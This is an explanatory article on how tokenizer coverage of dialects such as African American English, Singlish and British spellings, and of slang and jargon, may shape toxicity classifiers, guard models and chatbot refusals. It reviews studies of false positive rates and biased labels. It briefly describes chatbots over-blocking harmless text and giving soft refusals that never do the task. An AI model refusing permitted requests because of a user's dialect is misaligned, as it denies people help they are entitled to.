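# How tokenizer coverage of dialects and jargon shapes safety behavior and refusals

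## Tokens, dialects and the points where safety decisions are made

Language models read text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens using a fixed list, called a vocabulary, that engineers build from a sample of text. Words that occur often in the sample usually get their own token, and the tokenizer breaks rarer words into pieces. For example, a tokenizer might keep "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe (Yang, 2026, *The Dialect Tax*).

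Spellings like "buildin'" are more common in some communities than in others, and many of the systems that judge whether text is harmful are language models. The way a tokenizer splits a word might therefore affect whether a moderation system flags the person who wrote it, or whether a chatbot refuses to help. Researchers have found dialect gaps in classifiers, chatbots and training data. They commonly assume that uneven tokenization causes some of these gaps, but Yang calls it an open question whether the gaps start in the tokenizer.

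### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method from 1994. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to split words for translation systems in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and needed a separate dictionary for anything else. BPE starts from single characters or bytes. It counts every adjacent pair of units in the sample text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

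If a sample contains "doing" 10 times, "going" 5 times, "in" 3 times and "doin" once, the pair i + n occurs in all 19 words, so it merges first.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | "doing" | "going" | "doin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | d o i n g | g o i n g | d o i n |
| 1 | i + n | 19 | d o in g | g o in g | d o in |
| 2 | o + in | 16 | d oin g | g oin g | d oin |
| 3 | oin + g | 15 | d oing | g oing | d oin |
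| 4 | d + oing | 10 | doing | g oing | d oin |

If the designers stop here, the vocabulary holds nine tokens: five letters plus "in", "oin", "oing" and "doing". The tokenizer applies the merges to new text in the same order, so "doing" becomes one token and "doin" becomes two, "d" and "oin". A fifth merge would complete "going", and only a sixth would give "doin" its own token. Real vocabularies are far larger, but they also have limited room. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) reports that vocabularies usually hold 30,000 to 64,000 tokens for models of one language, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 200,000 for GPT-4o.

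The two tokens of "doin" have nothing in common with the single token of "doing", so a model has to learn from context that they are related. It also has few examples to learn from. After the fourth merge, "oin" occurs only once as a token in the sample, compared with ten occurrences of "doing", because every other "oin" has been merged into a longer unit. Sennrich and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which a unit such as "safeguar" is always merged into "safeguard", though they found no such units when they tested their systems.

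A tokenizer may split a spelling into pieces, as in Wegmann and colleagues' example of "doin" becoming "do" and "in". Whether it does depends partly on the sample of text used to build it. Wegmann and colleagues built tokenizers from four samples of about 1.5 billion words each: biomedical abstracts, Wikipedia, Twitter posts, and a mixture that included Reddit, books and news. A spelling that never occurs in the sample can never become a single token. The rules that cut text into word-like units before merging also matter. If they always separate digits from letters, "2day" cannot become a token however often people write it.

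Byte-level BPE can encode any word, however rare, because its vocabulary includes all 256 bytes, as Wang, Cho and Gu explained in *Neural Machine Translation with Byte-Level Subwords* (2019). How often a tokenizer falls back on bytes varies enormously by script. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), Zhang, Tong and colleagues found that with the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a Chinese model, bytes from broken-up characters made up 45% of the tokens in Amharic web text and 0.003% in Russian. Dialect spellings of English use the ordinary alphabet, so they break into letters and groups of letters instead. Poor coverage of a dialect therefore splits its words into smaller pieces and rarer tokens, but no text is lost.

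A tokenizer normally gives a string only one split, which researchers call its canonical tokenization, but the vocabulary allows others. With the nine toy tokens, "doing" could also be d + oing, d + oin + g, d + o + in + g, or five single letters. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, point out that the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write the full set for a string *x* as

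T(*x*) = { *t* ∈ V* : decode(*t*) = *x* }

where V* contains every finite sequence of vocabulary tokens and "decode" joins a sequence back into text. The canonical tokenization is one member of T(*x*). The other members are useful in experiments, because a researcher who feeds one of them to a model has changed the split and left every letter in place.

### Dialects, slang and jargon

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English spoken mainly by Black Americans. Other writers call it African American Vernacular English or African American Language, and each name has its own connotations (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*). Most studies compare it with Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach.

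AAE has its own grammatical rules, which differ from those of SAE. The Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), described AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected the labels "slang" and "broken English". The linguist Geoffrey Pullum describes some of these rules in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*. "He be singin'" means that he usually sings, not that he is singing now. Speakers may leave out "are" in the middle of a sentence but not at the end, so "I don't think you ready, are you?" omits the first "are" but must keep the second. Several negative words can mark a single negation, as in Italian.

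Pullum also explains that speakers of many English dialects use the ending "-in'", which replaces one nasal sound with another rather than dropping a sound. Many African Americans do not speak AAE. A spelling such as "doin'" is therefore weak evidence of who wrote it.

Whether a dialect differs in spelling or in grammar matters a good deal for tokenization. "He be working", an AAE sentence that Zhou and colleagues discuss, uses grammar that is rare in edited text, but its three words are common, so any English tokenizer should handle it as well as "he is working". If a classifier gets that sentence wrong, tokenization is probably not the cause.

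Singlish, the informal English of Singapore, borrows from Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages, often within one sentence. *LionGuard* (2024), a paper on a moderation classifier for Singapore, analyzes a forum comment about people having supper "after chionging". The word adds the English ending "-ing" to a romanized Chinese verb meaning "to rush". The comment ends in "liao", a particle meaning "already". It departs from SAE in vocabulary, spelling and grammar.

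Slang is narrower than a dialect. Pullum defines it as vivid, colloquial words or phrases that belong to a subculture and have no grammar of their own, and says most slang gives existing words new meanings. A tokenizer can therefore cover a slang word perfectly while the model misreads its meaning. Professional jargon, the specialized vocabulary of an occupation, can be both poorly covered and misread. A long drug name may break into many tokens, and a programmer who asks how to "kill" a process is using a common word in a harmless technical sense.

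### Where a system decides that text is harmful

A person's words can run into a safety decision at six points, some of them long before anyone types a prompt.

1. A data filter removes documents from the text on which a model will train. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training corpora, tests 16 automated filters. It also notes that the block list for C4, a widely used collection of web text, is known to remove AAE disproportionately. A block list matches words as strings of letters, so a language model's tokenizer has no part in that decision.
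2. A toxicity classifier scores how abusive or hateful a text is. Platforms apply the scores to users' posts, and developers apply them to training data and model output.
3. A reward model, which developers train on people's preference judgments, scores candidate responses. Developers then tune the language model toward responses with high scores.
4. Safety tuning trains the model to decline harmful requests. If the harmful examples contain more of a community's slang than the harmless ones do, the model could learn to treat the slang as a warning sign.
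5. A guard model is a separate language model that judges whether a prompt or a response breaks a policy. In the setup that Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) describe in *TWGuard*, it intercepts the user's prompt before the chatbot receives it, and the system can block the prompt or issue a warning.
6. A refusal comes from the chatbot itself. It may cite a policy, or it may be a soft refusal, such as a reply that asks for the full prompt and never does the task.

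A mistake at one decision point can carry over to another. To build training data for a Taiwanese guard model, Chu and colleagues first scored texts with two existing moderation services. People then labeled the texts this screening selected, and the team drew harmless examples from the low-scoring remainder. Harmful texts that both services missed could therefore enter the training data as safe.

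The classifier, the reward model, the guard model and the chatbot may each have a different tokenizer. The same spelling can be one token for the guard model and three for the chatbot behind it, so any claim about the effect of "the tokenizer" is ambiguous unless it specifies the system.

### False positives and missed harm

At each point, a system can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag or refuse harmless text (a false positive), or it can let harmful text through (a false negative). Chu and colleagues call these over-blocking, which makes a service less useful, and under-blocking, which makes it less safe. Chatbots have a middle option, since they can answer a sensitive question neutrally, but most guard models have to give a yes-or-no answer.

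The usual measure of over-blocking is the false positive rate:

false positive rate = harmless texts flagged ÷ all harmless texts

Suppose a classifier reads 200 harmless messages in AAE and flags 24 of them. Its false positive rate for AAE, the share of harmless messages it flags, is 24/200, or 12%. If it flags 12 of 200 harmless messages in SAE, that rate is 6%, so AAE writers face twice the risk of a wrongful flag. If the classifier also reads 50 harmful messages and misses 10, its false negative rate is 20%. Lowering the score needed for a flag would catch some of those 10 but would usually flag more harmless messages too.

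Even a low false positive rate can block many harmless prompts, because most text is harmless. Chu and colleagues assembled a pool of Taiwanese prompts in which 7.18% were unsafe, a share they chose to match real conversations. At about that share, 10,000 prompts would include some 9,300 harmless ones, and a 4% false positive rate would block 372 of them.

The formula also assumes that the harmless texts are correctly labeled. If human annotators had wrongly marked 20 of the 24 flagged AAE messages as toxic, those 20 would count as correct flags. The measured false positive rate would fall to 4/180, or 2.2%, and the classifier would appear to treat AAE better than SAE.

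Researchers also need to identify which texts are in AAE, and they can rarely ask the writers. *How AI Fails* (2025), which presents a teaching tool on dialect bias, takes 10,000 tweets of each variety from a large Twitter collection. It keeps only tweets that a statistical model assigns to the variety with more than 80% confidence. *Data Caricatures* uses a similar cutoff for web pages. These cutoffs probably select the writing with the strongest dialect features, so the resulting gaps may be larger than those an average AAE speaker would experience.

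### Four explanations for a dialect gap

If a careful study finds that a system flags harmless AAE more often than harmless SAE, the way the tokenizer splits words may be the cause. A model that receives "doin" as two rare tokens may represent it badly and then misjudge the sentence around it. The most direct test is to keep the text the same and change how it is split. Models train almost entirely on canonical splits and tend to do worse on any other, so the test should compare the gap between dialects under each split rather than the raw scores. Changing the split at the time of use also does not undo any effects the original tokenizer had on the model during training.

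To study that, researchers have to train new models with different tokenizers, as Wegmann and colleagues did with small 110-million-parameter models, and compare them on tasks. Comparing how well the models predict text is less reliable. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) showed that bits-per-byte, the standard measure for such comparisons, favors some tokenizers over others even when the models have learned nothing.

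Scarce training text is a rival explanation that is hard to separate from token splitting, because a word that was rare in the tokenizer's sample was probably rare in the model's training data too. *Data Caricatures* finds that AAE is often underrepresented in open training corpora. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) shows that a simple correlation can mislead. Across languages, fertility, the number of tokens per word, correlated at −0.755 with the strength of an internal direction that the paper associates with the model's assistant character. When the analysis of Qwen3-32B controlled for each language's share of a large web archive, fertility no longer predicted that strength (p = 0.544), but it still predicted how closely the direction resembled the English one (p = 0.005).

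Some evidence also comes from African American English (AAE) itself. Zhou and colleagues converted exam questions from Standard American English (SAE) to AAE by changing the grammar, without respellings such as "dat" for "that". The accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, still fell from 85.3% to 71.1% on social science questions, and odd spellings can hardly explain much of that drop. Some of it may come from the conversion, since a check that turned the questions back into SAE measured semantic equivalence at 93.7%.

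Biased labels would produce a gap with any tokenizer and any amount of text. If annotators read AAE as rude, a classifier that learns their judgments perfectly will reproduce the prejudice. Labels also depend on where the annotators live. Chu and colleagues observe that a prompt about same-sex marriage may call for different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, although people in both places speak Mandarin. Having new annotators from the community relabel the same texts would test whether biased labels explain the gap, but changing how finely the tokenizer splits those texts would not.

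The remaining possibility is that the system correctly applies a policy that ignores who is speaking. The Singlish glossary in the moderation instructions of *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes "ang moh", a term for white people, as sometimes neutral, so a flat ban on the term would catch harmless uses. Reclaimed slurs are a harder case. Members of the targeted group use them among themselves without contempt, but an outsider can type the same words as an attack. Because the tokens are identical, a guard model that receives only those words cannot tell the two speakers apart.

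## How unevenly tokenizers split dialect and jargon

Fertility measures how finely a tokenizer splits words. If a tokenizer *t* cuts a text *s* into |*t*(*s*)| tokens, then

fertility = |*t*(*s*)| ÷ number of words in *s*

A fertility of 1 means one token per word. Yang counts any string without a space as a word, so "buildin'" is one word even when a tokenizer cuts it into three tokens.

The token-length ratio compares whole texts that have the same meaning. For a sentence *s*<sub>A</sub> in one variety and its translation *s*<sub>B</sub> in another, Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, give it as

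length ratio = |*t*(*s*<sub>A</sub>)| ÷ |*t*(*s*<sub>B</sub>)|

The tokenizer of mBERT, an older multilingual model, produced 1.26 times as many tokens for German as for the same content in English. For Kannada, a southern Indian language with its own script, the ratio was 2.19.

Fertility and the length ratio can disagree when the two versions of a text have different numbers of words, because the length ratio equals the ratio of the two fertilities multiplied by the ratio of the two word counts. Suppose an SAE sentence has 10 words and 12 tokens, so its fertility is 1.2. An AAE version that omits two forms of "be", each a single token, has 8 words and 10 tokens. The tokenizer splits the eight remaining words exactly as before, but fertility rises to 1.25, indicating worse coverage of the AAE sentence, while the length ratio is 10/12, or 0.83, indicating better coverage.

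### English dialects

Yang measured tokenizers on two collections of parallel texts. ParallelAAVE pairs tweets in AAE with human-written SAE versions. MultiVALUE uses grammatical rules to convert SAE text from a question-answering dataset into AAE, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Yang checked that the pairs match in meaning by using a model to convert the texts into vectors and comparing the vectors. The average similarity was 0.92 for the tweets and above 0.98 for each MultiVALUE dialect, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts.

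The study covers seven tokenizers. Five use BPE: those of GPT-5, GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The other two, from the older models T5 and BERT, build their vocabularies differently. T5's starts with a large vocabulary and trims it, while BERT's chooses the merges that make the sample text most probable. On the tweets, AAE had higher fertility than SAE with all seven tokenizers, by an average of 0.07 tokens per word, or about two extra tokens in a 30-word tweet.

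This gap is small compared with those between languages. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports a fertility of 1.22 for English with o200k_base, the tokenizer that Yang tested for GPT-5, so an increase of 0.07 from that baseline is about 6%. The median African language had a fertility of 2.29, and N'Ko, which has its own West African script, had 10.87. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Amharic, which needs 3.48 times as many inference steps (the passes in which a model produces tokens) as well-resourced languages with the default vocabulary of Qwen2.5.

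On MultiVALUE, Yang found that the typical Appalachian, AAE or Chicano text had more tokens than its SAE original, while the typical Indian or Singaporean English text had fewer. Appalachian had the most and Singaporean the fewest, and the order of the dialects was the same for all seven tokenizers. Yang points out that the order loosely follows the incomes of the associated groups in the United States, but that comparison has only six data points and uses the median income of all Black Americans to represent AAE speakers.

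Differences in word count are a simpler explanation. Yang reports a similar order on all eight metrics, including the number of words, which does not depend on the tokenizer. The rules that produce the dialect text sometimes insert words. Wegmann and colleagues give an example from the same rule system, in which "How do I hire an ethical hacker?" becomes "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?" The second version needs more tokens however well the tokenizer covers it. Rules that delete words have the opposite effect, which probably accounts for much of the apparent advantage of Indian and Singaporean English. Real speakers might also combine these features differently or use fewer of them.

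Text can be hard for a model to predict even when it splits into few tokens. Yang also measured perplexity, which is higher when each token is harder for the model to predict.

| MultiVALUE dialect | Token length compared with SAE | Perplexity per token, as a multiple of SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Appalachian | longer | 2.10 |
| AAE | longer | 3.13 |
| Chicano | longer | 1.46 |
| Indian | shorter | 3.99 |
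| Singaporean | shorter | 4.92 |

The two dialects with the fewest tokens were the hardest to predict. This may be partly because dropping an easily predicted word such as "is" raises the average difficulty of the words that remain. Still, ranking the five dialects by token count alone would make Singaporean English look the best served.

The fertility gaps for AAE, Appalachian and Chicano English tended to shrink over about seven years of tokenizer releases (a correlation of about −0.75 with release date). But none of these trends remained statistically significant after Yang corrected for the number of tests.

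Tokenizers can split even an unstigmatized variety, such as British English, more finely than another. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms across nine tokenizers. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, British spellings averaged 2.77 tokens and American ones 2.65, a gap of 4.5%. Where the two varieties use different words, the British words averaged 2.57 tokens and the American ones 2.21, a gap of 16%. Eight of the nine tokenizers used fewer tokens for American spellings, while the tokenizer from the Italian model Velvet showed no significant difference. This is probably because American spellings are more common in training data, making up 73% to 87% of the occurrences in the six training corpora they examined.

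These gaps are larger than Yang's 0.07, but they cover only words that differ between the two varieties. The average gap in ordinary text would be much smaller, since most words are the same in both. Token counts also don't fully explain the preference for American English. When Nayeem and Rafiei compared sentences with equal numbers of tokens, the British sentence was still harder to predict for all ten model versions they tested.

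### What determines coverage

Three choices largely determine which words a BPE tokenizer keeps whole: the text used to build its vocabulary, the rule that first splits this text into word-like units, and the size of the vocabulary. Wegmann and colleagues varied one choice at a time and published some of the resulting splits. The table marks token boundaries with dots and omits separate tokens for spaces.

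| Choice | Setting | Resulting splits |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Wikipedia | queer, precursor, l·ma·o |
| Text | Twitter | queer, prec·urs·or, lmao |
| Text | Biomedical abstracts | qu·e·er, precursor, l·ma·o |
| Rule | Separate at spaces only | y'all, que·er, b4 |
| Rule | Llama 3's rule | y·'all, que·er, b·4 |
| Rule | GPT-2's rule | y·'·all, queer, b·4 |
| Size | 500 tokens | j·um·p·er, l·g·b·t·q·i·a·+ |
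| Size | 32,000 tokens | j·umper, l·g·bt·q·ia·+ |
| Size | 128,000 tokens | jumper, lgbt·q·ia·+ |

The internet abbreviation "lmao" became a single token only in the vocabulary built from Twitter. That vocabulary splits "precursor" into three pieces, while the ones built from Wikipedia and biomedical abstracts keep it whole. A vocabulary has limited room, so a token for one community's word takes the place of a token for another's. The biomedical vocabulary splits "queer" into three pieces, probably because the word is rare in abstracts.

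**Pre-splitting rule.** BPE never merges across the cuts this rule makes, so a rule that separates letters from digits prevents "b4" (for "before") and "2day" from becoming single tokens. A more permissive rule allows such tokens but doesn't guarantee them. Wegmann and colleagues also tried a rule that keeps each space attached to the following word, and "b4" was still split into two tokens.

A strict rule can split a dialect's contractions into more pieces but keep more of its ordinary words whole. Of the five rules Wegmann and colleagues tried, GPT-2's broke "y'all" into the most tokens, three, but was the only one that left "queer" whole. They explain that a vocabulary without mixtures of letters and punctuation has room for more tokens made only of letters.

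"Jumper", the British word for a sweater, became a single token only in vocabularies of 64,000 tokens or more. But a larger vocabulary does not necessarily narrow the gap between varieties of English. Gemma 3, with a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, had the lowest fertility (average tokens per word) of the nine tokenizers that Nayeem and Rafiei tested. It still used 0.13 more tokens per word for British spellings than for American ones, the same difference as GPT-4's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 100,000.

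Developers often reuse another company's tokenizer and inherit its coverage. StableLM 2 has a British developer, but Nayeem and Rafiei found that its tokenizer splits every American and British form on their list exactly as GPT-4's does. A model can therefore have a gap in coverage that a tokenizer trained on its own data would not have.

### Professional terms and slang

Ordinary tokenizers also split many professional terms into several tokens. *KL3M Tokenizers* (2025) presents tokenizers for legal and financial text. One of them encodes "certiorari" (an order by which a higher court reviews a case) and "habeas corpus" in one or two tokens each, while the tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama 3 use three to five. It encodes "EBITDA", a measure of company earnings, in one token instead of three to five.

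The KL3M tokenizer split a set of specialist terms into an average of 3.65 tokens each, compared with 4.85 for GPT-4o's tokenizer and 6.00 for Llama 3's. Its vocabulary is about the same size as Llama 3's, so its advantage probably comes mostly from the text used to build it. As with the British word list, these averages cover selected terms, and the difference would be smaller across a whole contract or financial report.

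Slang varies more in how it splits. An abbreviation such as "lmao" needs its own token to stay whole, while an old word with a new meaning, such as "blazing" for "excellent", splits as it did before. Researchers often test whether a model knows the new meaning by looking at the probability it gives the word in context. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Informal Language Processing*, collected slang from film subtitles and compared each slang word with a literal paraphrase in the same sentence. A model that knows the slang should give "blazing" a reasonable probability after "Good choice, that jacket is".

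The comparison goes wrong when the tokenizer splits one of the two words and keeps the other whole. These are the average probabilities from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model:

| How the tokenizer splits the pair | Literal word | Slang word |
|---|---|---|
| Both words are single tokens | 0.0293 | 0.014 |
| Only the literal word has several tokens | 0.285 | 0.0125 |
| Only the slang word has several tokens | 0.0208 | 0.182 |

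GPT-3 seems to favor the literal word over the slang word by about two to one when both are single tokens. It seems to favor the slang word by almost nine to one when only the slang word has several tokens, and the literal word by 23 to one when only the literal word does. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models.

This is probably because the later tokens of a word are easy to predict once the first has appeared. Suppose a word has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.01 for the first and 0.9 for the second given the first. Their average is 0.455, but the probability of the whole word is their product, 0.009. A researcher who averages the token probabilities could conclude that a model has learned a slang word well when the average is high only because the tokenizer split the word.

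To avoid this, Sun and colleagues kept only the 220 sentence pairs in which every model's tokenizer left both words whole. This makes the comparison fair but excludes the slang that tokenizers cover worst. In 5,052 sentences from a slang dictionary, GPT-3 and two older models gave much lower probabilities to slang recorded after 1980, especially British slang. Splitting cannot explain that drop, because every slang word in those sentences was a single token. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models saw recent American slang far more often in training than recent British slang.

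### Fairer tokenizers

Most research on tokenizer fairness compares languages. Two papers from 2023, *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* by Petrov and colleagues and *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* by Ahia and colleagues, showed that the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Many services charge by the token, so speakers of languages that need more tokens pay more. They also wait longer for answers and can fit less text into a model's context.

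Finer splitting often goes with lower accuracy too, though not reliably. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested 10 models on 16 African languages. More tokens per word consistently went with lower accuracy, but the link was statistically significant in only about half of the analyses. Each extra token per word went with a drop of up to 18.5 percentage points. At that maximum rate, the 0.07 extra tokens per word in AAE tweets would correspond to a drop of about 1.3 points, less than the gaps of 1.5 to 5.7 points that Yang measured on reasoning questions in AAE. This calculation is crude because it applies a correlation between languages to dialects of one language, but it suggests that token counts alone are unlikely to account for the whole AAE gap.

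Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed the way BPE chooses its merges. Ordinary BPE merges the pair that is most frequent in the whole sample, which favors languages with a lot of text. Their version works as follows:

1. It counts the tokens that each language currently needs for a small set of parallel texts.
2. It picks the language with the worst compression, which is the one that needs the most tokens.
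3. It finds the most frequent pair in that language's part of the sample, merges it, and applies the merge to every language.
4. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary is full.

They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens. For 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the coefficient fell from 0.064 with ordinary BPE to 0.007 with the new tokenizer, while average fertility rose slightly, from 3.99 to 4.08. They then trained models with 3 billion parameters, using a hybrid tokenizer that makes half of its merges in the ordinary way. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary BPE in 14 of 22 languages and lower in 6, but most of these differences were within the margin of error.

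These results treat English as a single language, so they do not show whether AAE or Singaporean English would benefit. Other recent work also compares languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) trains comparable tokenizers for 97 languages, and *MoTo* (2026) proposes a mixture of tokenizers to make multilingual models fairer.

Developers with enough text labeled by dialect could apply the parity-aware algorithm to dialects instead of languages, but it might help less than they hope. On texts like MultiVALUE's, the algorithm would count Singaporean English as the best-served dialect and favor other dialects when choosing merges, even though Singaporean English was the hardest for Yang's models to predict. The algorithm also could not remove a difference that comes from extra words because, as Foroutan and colleagues note, BPE cannot compress a text below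 the number of units that the pre-splitting rule creates.

Kanjirangat and colleagues computed length ratios for 54 languages and dialects and tested models on several tasks, including identifying dialects of Arabic and Swiss German. In the two multilingual models that identified dialects best, higher length ratios went with better identification, although the researchers had expected finer splitting to hurt. They explain that small pieces, such as an accent mark with its own token, can reveal a dialect even when the model has not learned what the pieces mean. A toxicity classifier could pick up the same clues and, if its training labels are biased, learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse.

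## Why toxicity classifiers flag African American English

The original evidence that toxicity classifiers penalize a dialect comes from studies of African American English (AAE) on Twitter, mostly published from 2019 to 2024. Most of the classifiers in these studies are small and simple by current standards. The studies still matter because they trace the bias from tweet collection to the final flag, and because they include both classifiers that process whole words and classifiers that process pieces of words.

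### Inferring dialect from tweets

Tweets aren't labeled by dialect, so most of these studies rely on a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) presented in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They started with 59.2 million tweets with location data, sent by 2.8 million US users in 2013. For each tweet, they recorded what share of residents were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian in the Census block group it came from, an area of about 600 to 3,000 people. They then averaged these shares across each user's tweets.

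The model learns a separate list of word probabilities for each of the four groups. It treats each tweet as a mixture of the four lists that tends to resemble the averages for its author's neighborhood but can differ from them. A tweet from a mostly Black neighborhood can therefore get a low AAE score if its words are more typical of tweets from elsewhere. Researchers usually count a tweet as AAE when its score is at least 80%.

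Blodgett and colleagues checked the model against known features of AAE. The model linked 30 of 31 respellings from earlier research to the AAE list, and "iont" ("I don't") was 931 times as likely there as in the other lists. Users with high AAE scores also wrote sentences like "I be tripping" about 12 times as often as users with high scores for white-associated language.

The method still makes several kinds of error. A neighborhood is only a rough proxy for a person, and not every AAE speaker is African American, as *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) points out. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that a tweet's AAE score correlated at only 0.21 with its author's self-reported race. The model also treats each word separately, so it would probably give "he be working" a low AAE score, since all its words are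 common.

Text-message abbreviations can also mislead the dialect classifier. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, used a lower cutoff of 60% to find more AAE tweets. One of the tweets they found, about Muslim divorce, had spellings such as "shd" and "dis" but was not in AAE.

These errors make it harder to isolate the tokenizer's effect. Blodgett and colleagues found that a large dictionary lacked 79% of the words most strongly associated with AAE, compared with 58% of those most strongly associated with white users. So the tweets that the model labels as AAE probably contain many spellings that a tokenizer would break up. A gap between these tweets and others could come from the spellings, the dialect's grammar, the topics or the swearing.

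### Collecting and labeling the tweets

Abuse is rare on Twitter, so researchers who build training data usually search for it with keywords. In 2017, Davidson and colleagues published a widely used dataset that started from the terms in Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate speech. Crowdworkers labeled its roughly 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) later explained in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that African American English (AAE) is over-represented in the dataset because some keywords common in AAE appeared on Twitter more often than the lexicon's other terms.

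As a result, the dataset contains hardly any examples of harmless AAE. Halevy and colleagues found that 98% of its AAE tweets had a toxic label, compared with 80% of its SAE tweets. In a larger dataset by Founta and colleagues, which has separate labels for hateful and abusive tweets, the shares were 84% for AAE and 26% for SAE.

These figures don't prove that the labels are wrong, since a keyword search may have found AAE tweets that really were offensive. Sap and colleagues tested the labeling itself by giving 1,351 tweets from the two datasets to three separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the tweet, another was also told its probable dialect, and the third was also told the author's likely race. Five people in each group rated each tweet. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

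| Information shown with the tweet | Offensive to you? | Could offend anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race of the author | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced how often raters thought that an AAE tweet could offend someone. Only the information about race significantly affected how often the raters were offended themselves.

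The instructions also told workers that certain words, and the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAE, so the drop in ratings may come partly from learning what these words mean and partly from a wish not to seem prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white, and the experiment did not test whether AAE speakers would have given the same ratings. Still, the ratings changed while the text stayed the same, and no tokenizer was involved in producing them, so this part of the bias would enter the training data whatever tokenizer the classifier used.

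Expert labels may not solve the problem. Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on a dataset that feminist and anti-racism activists labeled, and it flagged tweets by likely AAE users as sexist about twice as often as tweets by likely white users.

### From labels to false positives

A classifier learns which words are associated with toxic labels. Suppose a harmless word such as "dat" appears at the same rate in AAE tweets labeled toxic and those labeled harmless, and never appears in SAE tweets. In the Founta dataset, the odds that a tweet containing this word is labeled toxic would be 84 to 16, or 5.25, compared with 26 to 74, or 0.35, for SAE tweets. A classifier with no other information would treat the word as raising the odds of toxicity 15-fold.

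Real classifiers weigh many words at once, and some of the most influential words are offensive in some contexts. Sap and colleagues trained a simple model on single words from the Founta dataset. The two words it weighted most heavily as signs of hate were forms of the n-word that are strongly associated with AAE. But no single word explained the overall pattern, because almost all the correlations between AAE and toxic labels persisted when they removed every tweet containing a given word. The exception was the "hateful" label, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.141 to 0.047 after they removed tweets containing those two words.

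Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and measured its false positive rate.

| Training data | Wrong label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson dataset | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta dataset | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

"White-aligned" tweets are those that the dialect model associates with white users, and most of these studies use them in place of SAE.

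The first row is probably based on few tweets. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) followed the same data-splitting procedure and had only 49 harmless AAE tweets in its test portion of the Davidson dataset. With 49 tweets, a rate of 46.3% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the gap would remain large. Biased labels in the test data could also make these rates look lower than they are.

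The 2019 study by Davidson and colleagues used far more tweets. They trained classifiers on five datasets, the two above and one each from Waseem and Hovy, Waseem alone, and Golbeck and colleagues. They then ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by likely AAE users and 14.5 million by likely white users.

| Training data | Label | AAE users | White-aligned users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
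| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

These are the shares of all tweets that each classifier flagged, not false positive rates, because nobody had labeled the tweets for toxicity. If one group swore more, a fair classifier might also flag it more often. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the test on tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with the "-a" form of the n-word, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset classified 41.8% of the AAE users' tweets as offensive, compared with 34.7% of the white-aligned users', but it classified more of the white-aligned users' tweets as hate speech (64.5% compared with 57.8%). Most gaps shrank in this test and a few reversed, so differences in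 vocabulary probably explain much, but not all, of the original disparity.

### Whole words and subwords

Subword tokenization cannot explain the large gaps in these two studies, because their classifiers did not split words into pieces. Davidson and colleagues reduced each word to its stem, then used logistic regression on single stems and sequences of two or three. Sap and colleagues' network started from GloVe vectors, which represent each whole word as a list of numbers.

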